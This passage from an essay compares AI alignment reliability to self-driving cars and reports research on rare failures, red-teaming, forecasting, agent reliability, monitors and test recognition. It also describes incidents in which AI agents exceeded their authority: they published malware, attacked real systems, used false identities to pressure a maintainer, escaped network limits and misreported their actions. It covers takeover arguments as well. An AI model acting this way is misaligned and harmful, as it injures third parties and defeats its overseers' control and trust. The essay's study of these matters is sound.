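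Christiano learned from self-driving cars that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" was much larger than he would have guessed from the outside, and he expects to see the same gap throughout machine learning.

### Many errors or one property

People who argue about alignment's long tail often conflate two claims. One is that misalignment consists of many unrelated rare errors. The other is that alignment is one general property, such as trying to do what the developers want, which a system either has or lacks.

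A comment on Vance's essay illustrates the difference with airline pilots. Better training and instruments can make pilots' errors rarer, but more skill would not stop a pilot from deliberately flying into a mountain. The comment cites a Wikipedia list of eight such cases on commercial flights in fifty years, out of about a billion flights.

| | Many unrelated errors | One general property |
|---|---|---|
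| Effect of a fix | Removes one kind of failure | Changes behaviour almost everywhere, or only hides a symptom |
| Where the work lies | In the rare cases, and more so the heavier the tail | In finding a training method that produces the property, and in checking that it has |
| What a clean test record shows | Failures are rare on similar inputs | Very little, if a system without the property would also behave well in tests |
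| Effect of greater ability | Fewer errors | More danger from a system that lacks the property |

Karpathy's march of nines makes sense only when there are many errors to fix. If alignment is one property, early success could mean that most of the work is done, or that none of it has started. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has a hidden bad aim, and the system then passes 10,000 tests. A system without such an aim would certainly pass them all. If a system with such an aim would fail one test in a thousand, the clean record lowers the chance to about one in 200,000. If it would never fail a test, the chance is still 10%.

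The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats a red team, a group that hunts for inputs that make a system behave catastrophically, as a process that generates inputs with some small chance of success. A team that finds nothing has shown only that this chance is low. The centre also considers systems that pretend to be harmless during training so they can cause harm later. Even an enormous number of attempts may prove nothing about such systems. Christiano is more hopeful. He thinks that if such deception becomes a problem, researchers have a better than even chance of being able to study it beforehand in systems too weak to be catastrophic.

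*Coverage-Driven Alignment* frames the same distinction as one between safety and security. A safety engineer tries to make accidental collisions rare, while a security engineer must stop an attacker who looks for the worst case and uses it every time, so failure rates become meaningless. The post argues that keeping a mostly aligned model aligned in odd situations is a safety problem, and that defending against a misaligned one is closer to security. It acknowledges that it reasons about alignment by analogy. It also discusses a hard case from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. An AI trained to run a business would have to withhold information and manage what others believe, as human executives do, so doing the job well begins to overlap with being misaligned.

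Wentworth's own writing supports both the claim that alignment has a long tail and the claim that it doesn't. If people have to translate every wish by hand, alignment involves a long list of separate errors. But he also compares the problem to teaching English to a Korean speaker who doesn't know that there is a language to learn. Once somebody has conveyed the instruction "please learn this language", the hard part is over and the speaker can learn the rest from examples. In that version, the long tail appears only if that one instruction is slightly wrong. Shah hoped that a mostly aligned system would help people make it more aligned. Wentworth thought that an instruction to treat people's words as evidence of what they want might have this effect, but warned that a system that started with an inadequate way of correcting itself could not repair it later.

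Recent training experiments suggest that misaligned behaviours have something in common. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a fault found in models across the industry, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's summary, training Claude on prompts very like the test made blackmail much rarer but did not improve its results on a separate alignment assessment. Training on documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, did improve its alignment, although this material looked nothing like the tests. The stories should not have helped if misaligned behaviours were unrelated. Still, alignment improved by degrees, which suggests that it is not a property a system either has or lacks.

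In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found a common cause behind different behaviours. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on documents about how the models ought to behave. Two models could then go through identical alignment training and end up with different values, depending on the documents. A developer who looked only at the alignment training data would not have known which values to expect.

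These results suggest that the number of rare situations is a poor guide to how much work alignment will take, because the right training can improve behaviour in many of them at once. That training may still leave exceptions, which could have a long tail of their own.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting incoherently. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and split the error into bias, which stays the same across runs, and variance, which changes between them. Whether larger models were more or less incoherent depended on the experiment, so they doubt that scale alone will remove incoherence. They expect future AI to cause occasional industrial accidents and think it is less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal.

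Incoherent errors would be easier to deal with than consistent ones. If a model chooses a harmful action at random in one run in a hundred, a majority vote among three independent runs will select that action only about three times in 10,000. Voting doesn't remove a consistent error, because the model makes the same error in every run.

But rare failures may look incoherent whatever their cause. If a run scores 1 when it ends in harm and 0 when it does not, and the probability of harm is *p*, then the average squared error is *p*. Of this, *p*² is bias and *p*(1 − *p*) is variance, so the share due to variance is 1 − *p*. If a system fails in one run in a hundred, 99% of its error is variance, even if it has a consistent hidden aim and acts on it only that often. If it acts on that aim in only one situation, and none of the tasks includes that situation, the measurement will not detect the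 aim.

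## Rare failures measured in language models and agents

Wentworth and Shah argued mostly from invented numbers, but other researchers have measured how often language models fail and how consistently AI agents work. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running programs or using a browser. Much of this evidence concerns mistakes rather than misaligned behaviour, but it is still relevant because a long tail should be recognisable by few failures in tests and many unrelated ones once a system is widely used.

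### Redwood's injury filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to make a neural network almost totally reliable. The researchers chose a task that people could judge easily. A language model read three sentences from a fan fiction story and wrote a fourth, and the system had to avoid any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. A smaller model, the classifier, scored each proposed sentence for injury, and the system discarded those that scored above a threshold.

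The team trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled snippets and then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote snippets that described injuries but that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased the successful attacks to produce more. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, the team added the new attacks to the training data and trained a new classifier, a method called adversarial training.

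To measure reliability on ordinary text, the team had people label 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time for a contractor to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

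Two misses in 100,033 snippets is about 4.7 nines of reliability, but the classifier did equally well before any adversarial training. A version from partway through that training missed three, which gives 99.997%, the same reliability Vance cited for the best text generator he mentioned. These counts are too small to show whether the versions differ, since two misses in 2,447 injuries are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

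Most of the reliability came from a very cautious threshold. The system discarded any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. In the test set, one snippet in 41 contained an injury, compared with only about one in 37,000 of the snippets the final classifier accepted, a gain of nearly three nines. The classifier also rejected a quarter of the harmless snippets, but human raters still found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones. Waymo did something similar when it kept its cars off difficult roads. The method works well for stories because the model can always propose another sentence, but an agent that has to repair a particular database has fewer alternatives.

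The contractors' results show the gap between average-case and worst-case performance. Random sampling found a miss about once in 50,000 snippets, but a person with the tool needed only 26 minutes to construct one, even after adversarial training had doubled the time required.

Redwood later said that its first announcement of the project had been too positive. It had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced a passage describing an injury, and it had fallen well short. After publication, a researcher spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a passage with an obviously fatal injury, which the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of describing an injury. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks. The team had retrained the classifier only once during the last round, so contractors could keep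 using the same few tricks. The contractors had also mostly submitted borderline injuries, which taught the classifier little about the worst ones.

The team also came to think it had picked the wrong kind of task. A small classifier can let an injury through because it lacks the ability to understand the sentence. The catastrophes that worried Redwood, such as a model breaking into a data centre and feeding its operators false information, require skill. A model with that skill should also be able to refrain from such acts if training gives it the right incentives, and the team counted this among its main reasons for optimism. Shah had made a similar argument to Wentworth. If they are right, the classifier's miss rate is weak evidence of how hard alignment will be.

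### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users who each have one conversation a week, and one conversation in a million goes badly wrong. That is 1,200 bad conversations a week. A test the size of Redwood's, with 100,000 conversations, would have only about a 10% chance of including any such failure. Whether 1,200 a week is tolerable depends on the failure, since a company can survive that many rude answers but perhaps not that many sets of working instructions for a poison.

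Developers can collect test data much faster than carmakers. This service would accumulate the 3 million conversations without a failure that the 3/*F* rule requires in about 25 minutes, whereas Kalra and Paddock's hundred test cars would need 12.5 years to reach their threshold for deaths. But somebody has to recognise the bad answer among a million good ones, which is harder than noticing a fatal crash. Users will also have received the bad answers by the time anyone counts them.

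Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to estimate the risk of rare failures before a model's release. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer in a test might get an unsafe one on the next attempt. The query's elicitation probability is the chance that it gets an unsafe answer on any one attempt. An ordinary test records only whether a failure happened, while the elicitation probability also shows how close the model came to failing, much as near misses give engineers information that a crash count leaves out.

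The forecast takes four steps:

1. Testers collect a sample of queries, say 1,000, of the kind they expect after release.
2. They estimate each query's elicitation probability *p*. They can sample many answers and count the bad ones. If they care about one specific answer, they can calculate its probability directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word, which is much cheaper.
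3. They take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and convert each *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*).
4. They plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such a query is, fit a straight line and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is straight. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches, the line means that

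−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*β*),

where the testers get *C* and *β* from the fit. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies −ln *Q* by the same fraction.

As an invented example, say one query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in a thousand has a probability of at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks in magnitude by a third, from −6 to −4, and it shrinks by a third again each time the queries become another ten times rarer.

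| Queries | Chance that the riskiest query produces the behaviour on one attempt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

The first two rows come from the test and the other three from the forecast. A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failure. Yet a million users' queries would probably include one that the model fails on about once in every 15 attempts.

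Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models from 2024. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from small subsets, and checked the forecasts against the rest. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, their estimate for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all combinations of sample sizes, that figure was 72%. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the top ten, did worse. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the main method.

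The forecasts' average error over all settings was 1.7 powers of ten. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one power of ten, the rest were off by at least 3.5 on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Many of these larger errors involved tiny probabilities, and it matters little whether a query fails once in a billion attempts or once in a trillion. But a developer who needs to know whether a failure will occur ten times a week or 10,000 times would still find the method unreliable.

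The results for misaligned behaviour were mixed. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it to choose between two actions, one of which gained power, avoided a shutdown or copied the model's data elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. When no instructions in the test sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, the errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18. Developers most need forecasts in these cases, where the method had only a small advantage. A model's answer to a two-option question may also differ from what it does during a real task.

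The forecasts covered at most a few thousand times as many queries as the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to 1.2 billion conversations would mean extrapolating by a factor of 1.2 million, and in a related experiment the forecasts' tendency to overestimate grew with the distance extrapolated. The method also assumes that users send the same kinds of query as testers, but people who want to misuse a model change their queries when the first ones fail.

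Within these limits, the method weakens one of Wentworth's premises, that a team can fix only the failures that have already come up. A developer can act on a forecast before anyone receives the bad answer. But the developer has to specify the behaviour first, so the method can find rare triggers for a known kind of failure, not a kind that nobody has thought to look for.

The finding that total risk could be high even when no single query was very dangerous fits the long-tail picture well. If each of 500,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99%. Blocking the ten riskiest queries would barely reduce that chance, as in Koopman's unfavourable case.

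### Longer tasks and repeated runs

Agents have more opportunities to fail than chatbots, since one task can take hundreds of steps. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by the known or estimated time a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

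The simplest model of such failures is a constant risk in every minute of the task, like the constant risk per mile in Kalra and Paddock's formula. The chance of getting through *t* minutes is then e^(−*λt*), and the ratio between the two horizons is fixed:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32.

If Opus 4.5 had a constant risk of failure per minute of a task, its 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, more than three times the actual 27 minutes. A constant risk would also imply 94% success on 27-minute tasks, but Opus 4.5 achieved 80%, so it failed on these fairly short tasks about three times as often as expected.

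One possible reason is that the model fails some tasks whatever their length. If 16% of tasks are like this and the model has a constant risk of failure of about 0.18% per minute on the rest, its success rates match both horizons. Another is that many failures happen at the start. An agent that misreads its instructions in the first minute fails whether the task takes half an hour or five hours. Long tasks may also leave more time to notice and correct a mistake. METR estimates both horizons from one fitted curve, so the 80% figure also depends partly on the curve's shape.

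Two numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the answer matters to anyone who wants reliable agents. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, a company could add nines of reliability by dividing work into short pieces and checking each one. If the model fails at 16% of tasks regardless of their length, even very short pieces would leave it at 84%, below the 90% needed for the first nine. The company would instead have to learn which tasks not to give the model, as Waymo learned which roads to avoid.

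Repeated runs of the same task help to separate these explanations. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports on an agent that uses OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) to operate a computer through its screen. In ten attempts at each task, the agent succeeded every time on about 36% of the tasks, some of the time on about 42%, and never on about 22%.

No single success rate could produce this pattern. The rate would have to be about 14% per run to match the share of tasks the agent failed every time, but about 90% to match the share it completed every time. The tasks must therefore differ greatly in difficulty, which supports the idea that the agent cannot do some of them at all. Chance matters too, because 42% of the tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Even the tasks that succeeded in all ten runs may sometimes fail, since ten successes show with 95% confidence only that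 the success rate is above about 74%.

The same paper traces inconsistency to randomness during execution, ambiguous instructions, and variation in how the agent behaves. Of these, ambiguity is the most closely related to alignment. When a request has two reasonable readings, an agent may follow one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and a user who got a good result on Monday may see no reason to check Tuesday's.

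Counting successes can also hide differences in how an agent gets its results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore distinguishes consistency of outcome from consistency of trajectory, meaning whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order each time. An accountant who has approved the way an agent reconciled one month's books can't assume that it will work the same way next month. For alignment, how an agent does a job can matter more than whether it finishes, because it may finish in every run but use a password without permission in one of them.

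Newer agents do better, but by less than one nine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% for the company's September 2026 model on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap to a perfect score shrank by a fifth, or a tenth of a nine. All of these figures measure capability, not alignment.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a hacking exercise. The exercise used a simulated network, and AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 such actions across 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to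 pressure a maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and Scientific American reported that AISI considered this the clearest example of such behaviour it had seen.

The overall rate was 8% (ten of 122 runs), but it varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, in 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other, in 35 runs. The remaining five models had none in 44 runs combined, but their average rate could still have been as high as about 7% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

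Even these figures hold only if the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left. The ten runs may therefore be closer to one incident that spread than to ten separate failures. Requests for help from Waymo's cars were similarly linked during the San Francisco blackout.

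AISI had also created conditions that made misbehaviour more likely. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against harmful hacking, neither of which reflects how the public uses these models. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look unsolvable within the intended limits. But the agent also exceeded those limits in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI does not know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or to what extent the agents believed the scenario was fictional.

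In July, OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. That is a large improvement, but how many nines of reliability it represents depends on the number of trials.

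OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a smaller improvement on more ordinary work. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain of 0.3 nines. The overview also acknowledges that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the flags depend partly on that reasoning, some of the drop could come from failures that the monitoring now misses. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* disputes the company's alignment results, partly because models often recognise that they are being tested.

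In separate tests, AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A model can therefore score perfectly on the test its developer built after an incident and still do worse than its predecessor on another test of much the same fault. Waymo had similar trouble with its fixes for school-bus stops.

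### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the model because of internal test results. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on telling users what work it had done. In some tests, the model carried on without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or misreported its actions.

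Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* also reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping early. Jain described a balance between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. Uber's engineers faced a similar choice when they delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms. When two goals conflict like this, improving reliability on one can reduce it on the other, so gains in reliability may not accumulate from one version to the next.

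During training on 20 September, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to work offline got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That delay is harmless if the agent only chats, but it would be far too long if it were deleting records. OpenAI then paused training and other work with its most capable models.

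Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The restriction is like limiting a self-driving car to a smaller operational design domain, which lowers the risk without making the model better aligned. OpenAI said the new model follows users' directions more closely when it produces documents and spreadsheets, but this is different from asking before it exceeds its authority. The delay was short compared with those in self-driving, and OpenAI could have kept it short by fixing the fault, accepting more of it or making the model less persistent.

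### Rare or still common?

Serious failures are probably already rare in ordinary conversation. With 1.2 billion conversations a week, a 1% rate would mean 12 million failures a week, which would be hard to miss. Agents that work on hard tasks with few restrictions fail much more often. Testers find unauthorised actions within dozens of runs, so the least reliable models have not reached even the first nine (90% reliability) on this kind of work.

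That comparison depends on the unit, as it does for cars. If each of AISI's runs had involved 1,000 actions, the 19 unsanctioned actions would be about one in 6,400, or 3.8 nines per action. It also depends on the conditions. AISI and OpenAI were looking for failures with safeguards off, so their results don't estimate the failure rate in everyday use. But companies want to give agents longer and harder tasks with less supervision, which makes everyday use more like the tests.

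Cutting failures from AISI's 8% of runs to one in a million would add about five nines of reliability. At the pace Karpathy remembered from Tesla, that would take 8 to 12 years. Nothing shows that alignment will keep to that pace, and the rate on OpenAI's scope test fell from 48% to 0% between two models. For now, the fault is common enough that engineers can reproduce it in an afternoon, which nobody could do with a surprise that occurs once in 100 million miles. They have more trouble finding a fix that works in other settings and in the next version.

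The reported failures are also similar. In the Hugging Face break-in, AISI's exercise and the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, an agent kept pursuing a difficult task past the limits of what people had authorised. This is only slight evidence that alignment failures have a few general causes, because under the 1/*k*² law the most common kind accounts for 61% of failures at the start. Even a system with a very long tail would therefore show mostly one fault until engineers fixed it.

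## Which of driving's methods alignment can use

Waymo limited where its cars could go, had them stop and ask for help, added cities gradually, and compared its crash rate with that of human drivers. AI developers use some version of nearly all these methods. Stopping works better for software than for cars, but most of the other methods work less well for software.

### Limits on tasks and permissions

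An AI agent's operational design domain is the set of tasks it may take on and the permissions it has, such as which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. A bookkeeping agent that can read bank records but can't make payments won't send money to a fraudster, even if the fraudster's invoice is of a kind nobody foresaw. Such limits therefore cover a large part of the long tail of rare cases at once.

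Limits on where a system can act work only if they are actually enforced. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during hacking exercises. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | How it treated the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public store of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database | Kept stating that the internet was simulated |
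| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties | Concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, then realised it wasn't and stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

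One wrong setting gave these models access to the whole internet, whereas a Waymo with a map of Phoenix is unlikely to end up in Denver because of a single wrong setting. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were in scope, so with the barrier missing, nothing limited where the models could look.

Limiting an AI system also protects people only from that system. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that a developer who builds only weak or tightly restricted AI does nothing to stop someone else from building dangerous AI. Waymo had reckless competitors too, but their cars could hurt only the people near them.

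### Stopping and asking for help

A self-driving car can cause trouble by stopping. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former safety adviser to NHTSA, describes a driver stuck among 20 Cruise cars that had lost contact with their remote centre. In June 2022 another Cruise car braked halfway through a left turn because it had wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn. The oncoming car hit it, and passengers in both cars were injured.

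A pause is a safe state far more often for a software agent than for a car in traffic. A stopped car can block an ambulance, whereas most office work can wait until somebody answers the agent's question. A pause can still do harm if, for example, the agent stops halfway through moving a company's records.

The agent still needs a way to stop, which the early Opus 4.6 apparently lacked, and it has to use it. The internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its targets were real, but when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, it carried on with the attack in most runs. A car that stops because its sensors disagree has no reason to prefer one interpretation over another, but training had rewarded these models for finishing tasks, which may have pushed them towards whichever interpretation let them continue.

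Human approval of an AI agent's actions is the closest equivalent of remote assistance. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and a person spends ten seconds on each, approving them all takes nearly three hours. Companies therefore want people to check only the risky actions, which something else has to pick out. Suppose software flags nine in ten harmful actions and the person rejects nine in ten of those. Together they stop 81%, which cuts the failure rate about fivefold, a gain of 0.7 nines. The person may do worse after months of approving harmless requests, as Uber's safety driver did on familiar roads. A reviewer also may not understand what a page of code will do, whereas a remote assistant can see at a glance that an object in the road is an empty bag.

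Another AI system can do the checking, and Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. The filters in its coding product would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied closely. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led it to conclude that the setting was simulated. Waymo's remote staff can see the street through the car's cameras, so they don't have to rely on the car's interpretation. A monitor likewise needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, or the same mistake will mislead both systems.

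### Release in stages

A developer can release a new model to a small group first, or grant it permissions one at a time, much as Waymo expanded city by city. Even a small release can expose rare failures quickly. If a chatbot has 1.2 billion conversations a week and its developer routes 1% of them to a new version, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations will happen about 12 times in the first week, though the developer may not notice it.

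The early stages have to resemble the later ones, though. Short conversations reveal little about how a model behaves during a day of unsupervised work. A single agent's behavior may also be a poor guide to how a group will behave. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents with a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. Waymo had similarly learned from the San Francisco blackout that the behavior of single cars can be a poor guide to how a fleet will behave.

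Staged release also doesn't prevent harm done before the first stage. All four Claude incidents took place in the kind of tests the company runs before release, and a car on a test drive killed Elaine Herzberg.

### Incident reports and a human benchmark

A car crash leaves damage and often witnesses, but an AI company may have to search for its incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, until August, when staff were gathering records for METR. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

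The four incidents comprised seven runs, or one in about 69 million transcripts. Most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, so the rate doesn't amount to nearly eight nines of reliability. Safety researchers would need to know how many transcripts did give it an opportunity, just as Waymo's crash counts mean little without its mileage.

The first explanation of an incident can also be wrong. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept calling the internet a simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what it said. METR will now investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff. This resembles an NTSB inquiry, except that METR works under an agreement with Anthropic.

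A benchmark for "safe enough" is harder to find in alignment than in driving. Waymo's cars can be compared with people driving the same streets, because the police record many of their crashes. A similar comparison for AI systems would need figures on how often staff exceed their authority or mislead a customer, which few employers have. Even in driving, figures on human drivers are easy to misuse. IEEE Spectrum criticises companies for citing a statistic that drivers cause 94% of crashes, because NHTSA had warned that a driver's error was only the last event in a chain of causes. Replacing the driver would therefore not prevent all of those crashes.

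Evan Hubinger makes a more direct comparison in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He writes that most current language models seem pretty well aligned to him, and that he would find it a close call whether to trust what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection or what a median human would. But matching a median human may not be enough, because a flaw in a widely used model is present in every firm that uses it, while a dishonest employee can rob one firm. Humans also stop being a usable benchmark once a system can do things that no person can.

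### Systems that recognise a test

A car brakes on a test track much as it does on a street, unless somebody has programmed it to do otherwise. But a language model can detect signs that it is being tested, and if it behaves better when it detects them, it will pass tests and then fail in use.

The Claude incidents involved the opposite mistake, since models treated the real internet as a test. To study this, Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%, an improvement of about 0.4 nines. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. The 30% therefore measures harmful actions in an exercise that the models could tell was simulated. It does not show how often models recognise tests in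 general, or how often these two would attack a real system.

We lack a figure for how often a model mistakes a real system for a simulated one. Suppose a model attacks half of the systems it thinks are simulated and none of those it thinks are real. If it misjudges one real system in 1,000, it will attack one real system in 2,000. To measure that directly, testers would have to let the model act on real systems.

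A model's statements may not establish what it believes is real, either. Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was genuine. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time, were much more likely to interpret them as coming from a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. When it examined the model's internal activity, it found only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

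When a model can recognize tests, developers have more work to do, because they need either tests that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use or evidence from inside the model. They can also misjudge which failures are common, because a failure that is common in use can look rare in tests.

### The first critical try

The worst robotaxi crash kills only the people in and around the car, and engineers can learn from it. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that an inventor of an older machine who forgot the brakes might kill the driver, but a comparable mistake with superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

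Yudkowsky calls the first attempt at which this could happen the first critical try. The argument he published in 2022 has roughly four steps:

1. Somebody will eventually run an AI system that is able to kill everyone, since one developer's restraint does not bind the others for long.
2. If that system is misaligned, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.
3. Developers cannot train it by letting it do lethal things and penalising it afterwards. They have to train for safe behaviour in safe conditions and hope that it carries over to dangerous ones.
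4. A more capable system has options that weaker ones lacked, so some problems will appear for the first time at that point. For example, a system might behave well only until it is strong enough to stop pretending.

If all this is right, an alignment method has to work the first time, on a system unlike any its inventors could test.

In 2026 Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with Viking 1, an American probe on Mars. Engineers could repair its software by radio, but an update they sent in 1982 to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so no later update could reach it. When Waymo's first fix for school buses failed, the company could send another because a faulty car can't block updates, but a sufficiently capable AI might be able to.

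Paul Christiano replied to the 2022 version in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that there is only one critical try but argues that developers can learn useful things before it. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures, including deception, and experiment on them. He also thinks current methods don't require one great leap from weak systems to strong ones, because developers train AI continuously as it becomes more capable. He expects weaker AI to speed up alignment research a good deal before any system is catastrophically dangerous.

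But Christiano concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, whereas people usually solve technical problems because failures force them to. In driving, rare failures kept the driver in the car, which forced carmakers to keep working on them or give up, but a company can sell an assistant that is aligned most of the time. He concludes that the single critical try makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" and has a much smaller effect on the scientific one.

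Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he said experiments don't teach enough, not that they teach nothing. Others point out that people have done hard things on the first attempt after rehearsing the parts, as with the Moon landing. Still others hope to avoid a critical try by never letting AI systems gain the power to overcome humanity.

The main question is how well lessons from weaker AI systems carry over to stronger ones, and a run of successes is weak evidence that they do. If developers released ten generations of AI in a row and each proved safe, then by the formula that Kalra and Paddock used, we could say with 95% confidence only that the chance of failure per generation is below 26%. Even that assumes the eleventh generation resembles the first ten, which is in dispute.

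The Claude incidents provide some evidence for both sides. A system too weak to cause a catastrophe showed a dangerous tendency, its developer wrote new tests, and later models did better, much as Christiano would expect. But the company's pre-release tests had not revealed how severe the tendency was.

A failure may be final, which makes mistakes more serious but doesn't by itself add work. If Yudkowsky is also right that lessons carry over badly, the total work grows, because developers would have to get right in advance what Waymo could learn by trial and error.

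### A new system with every generation

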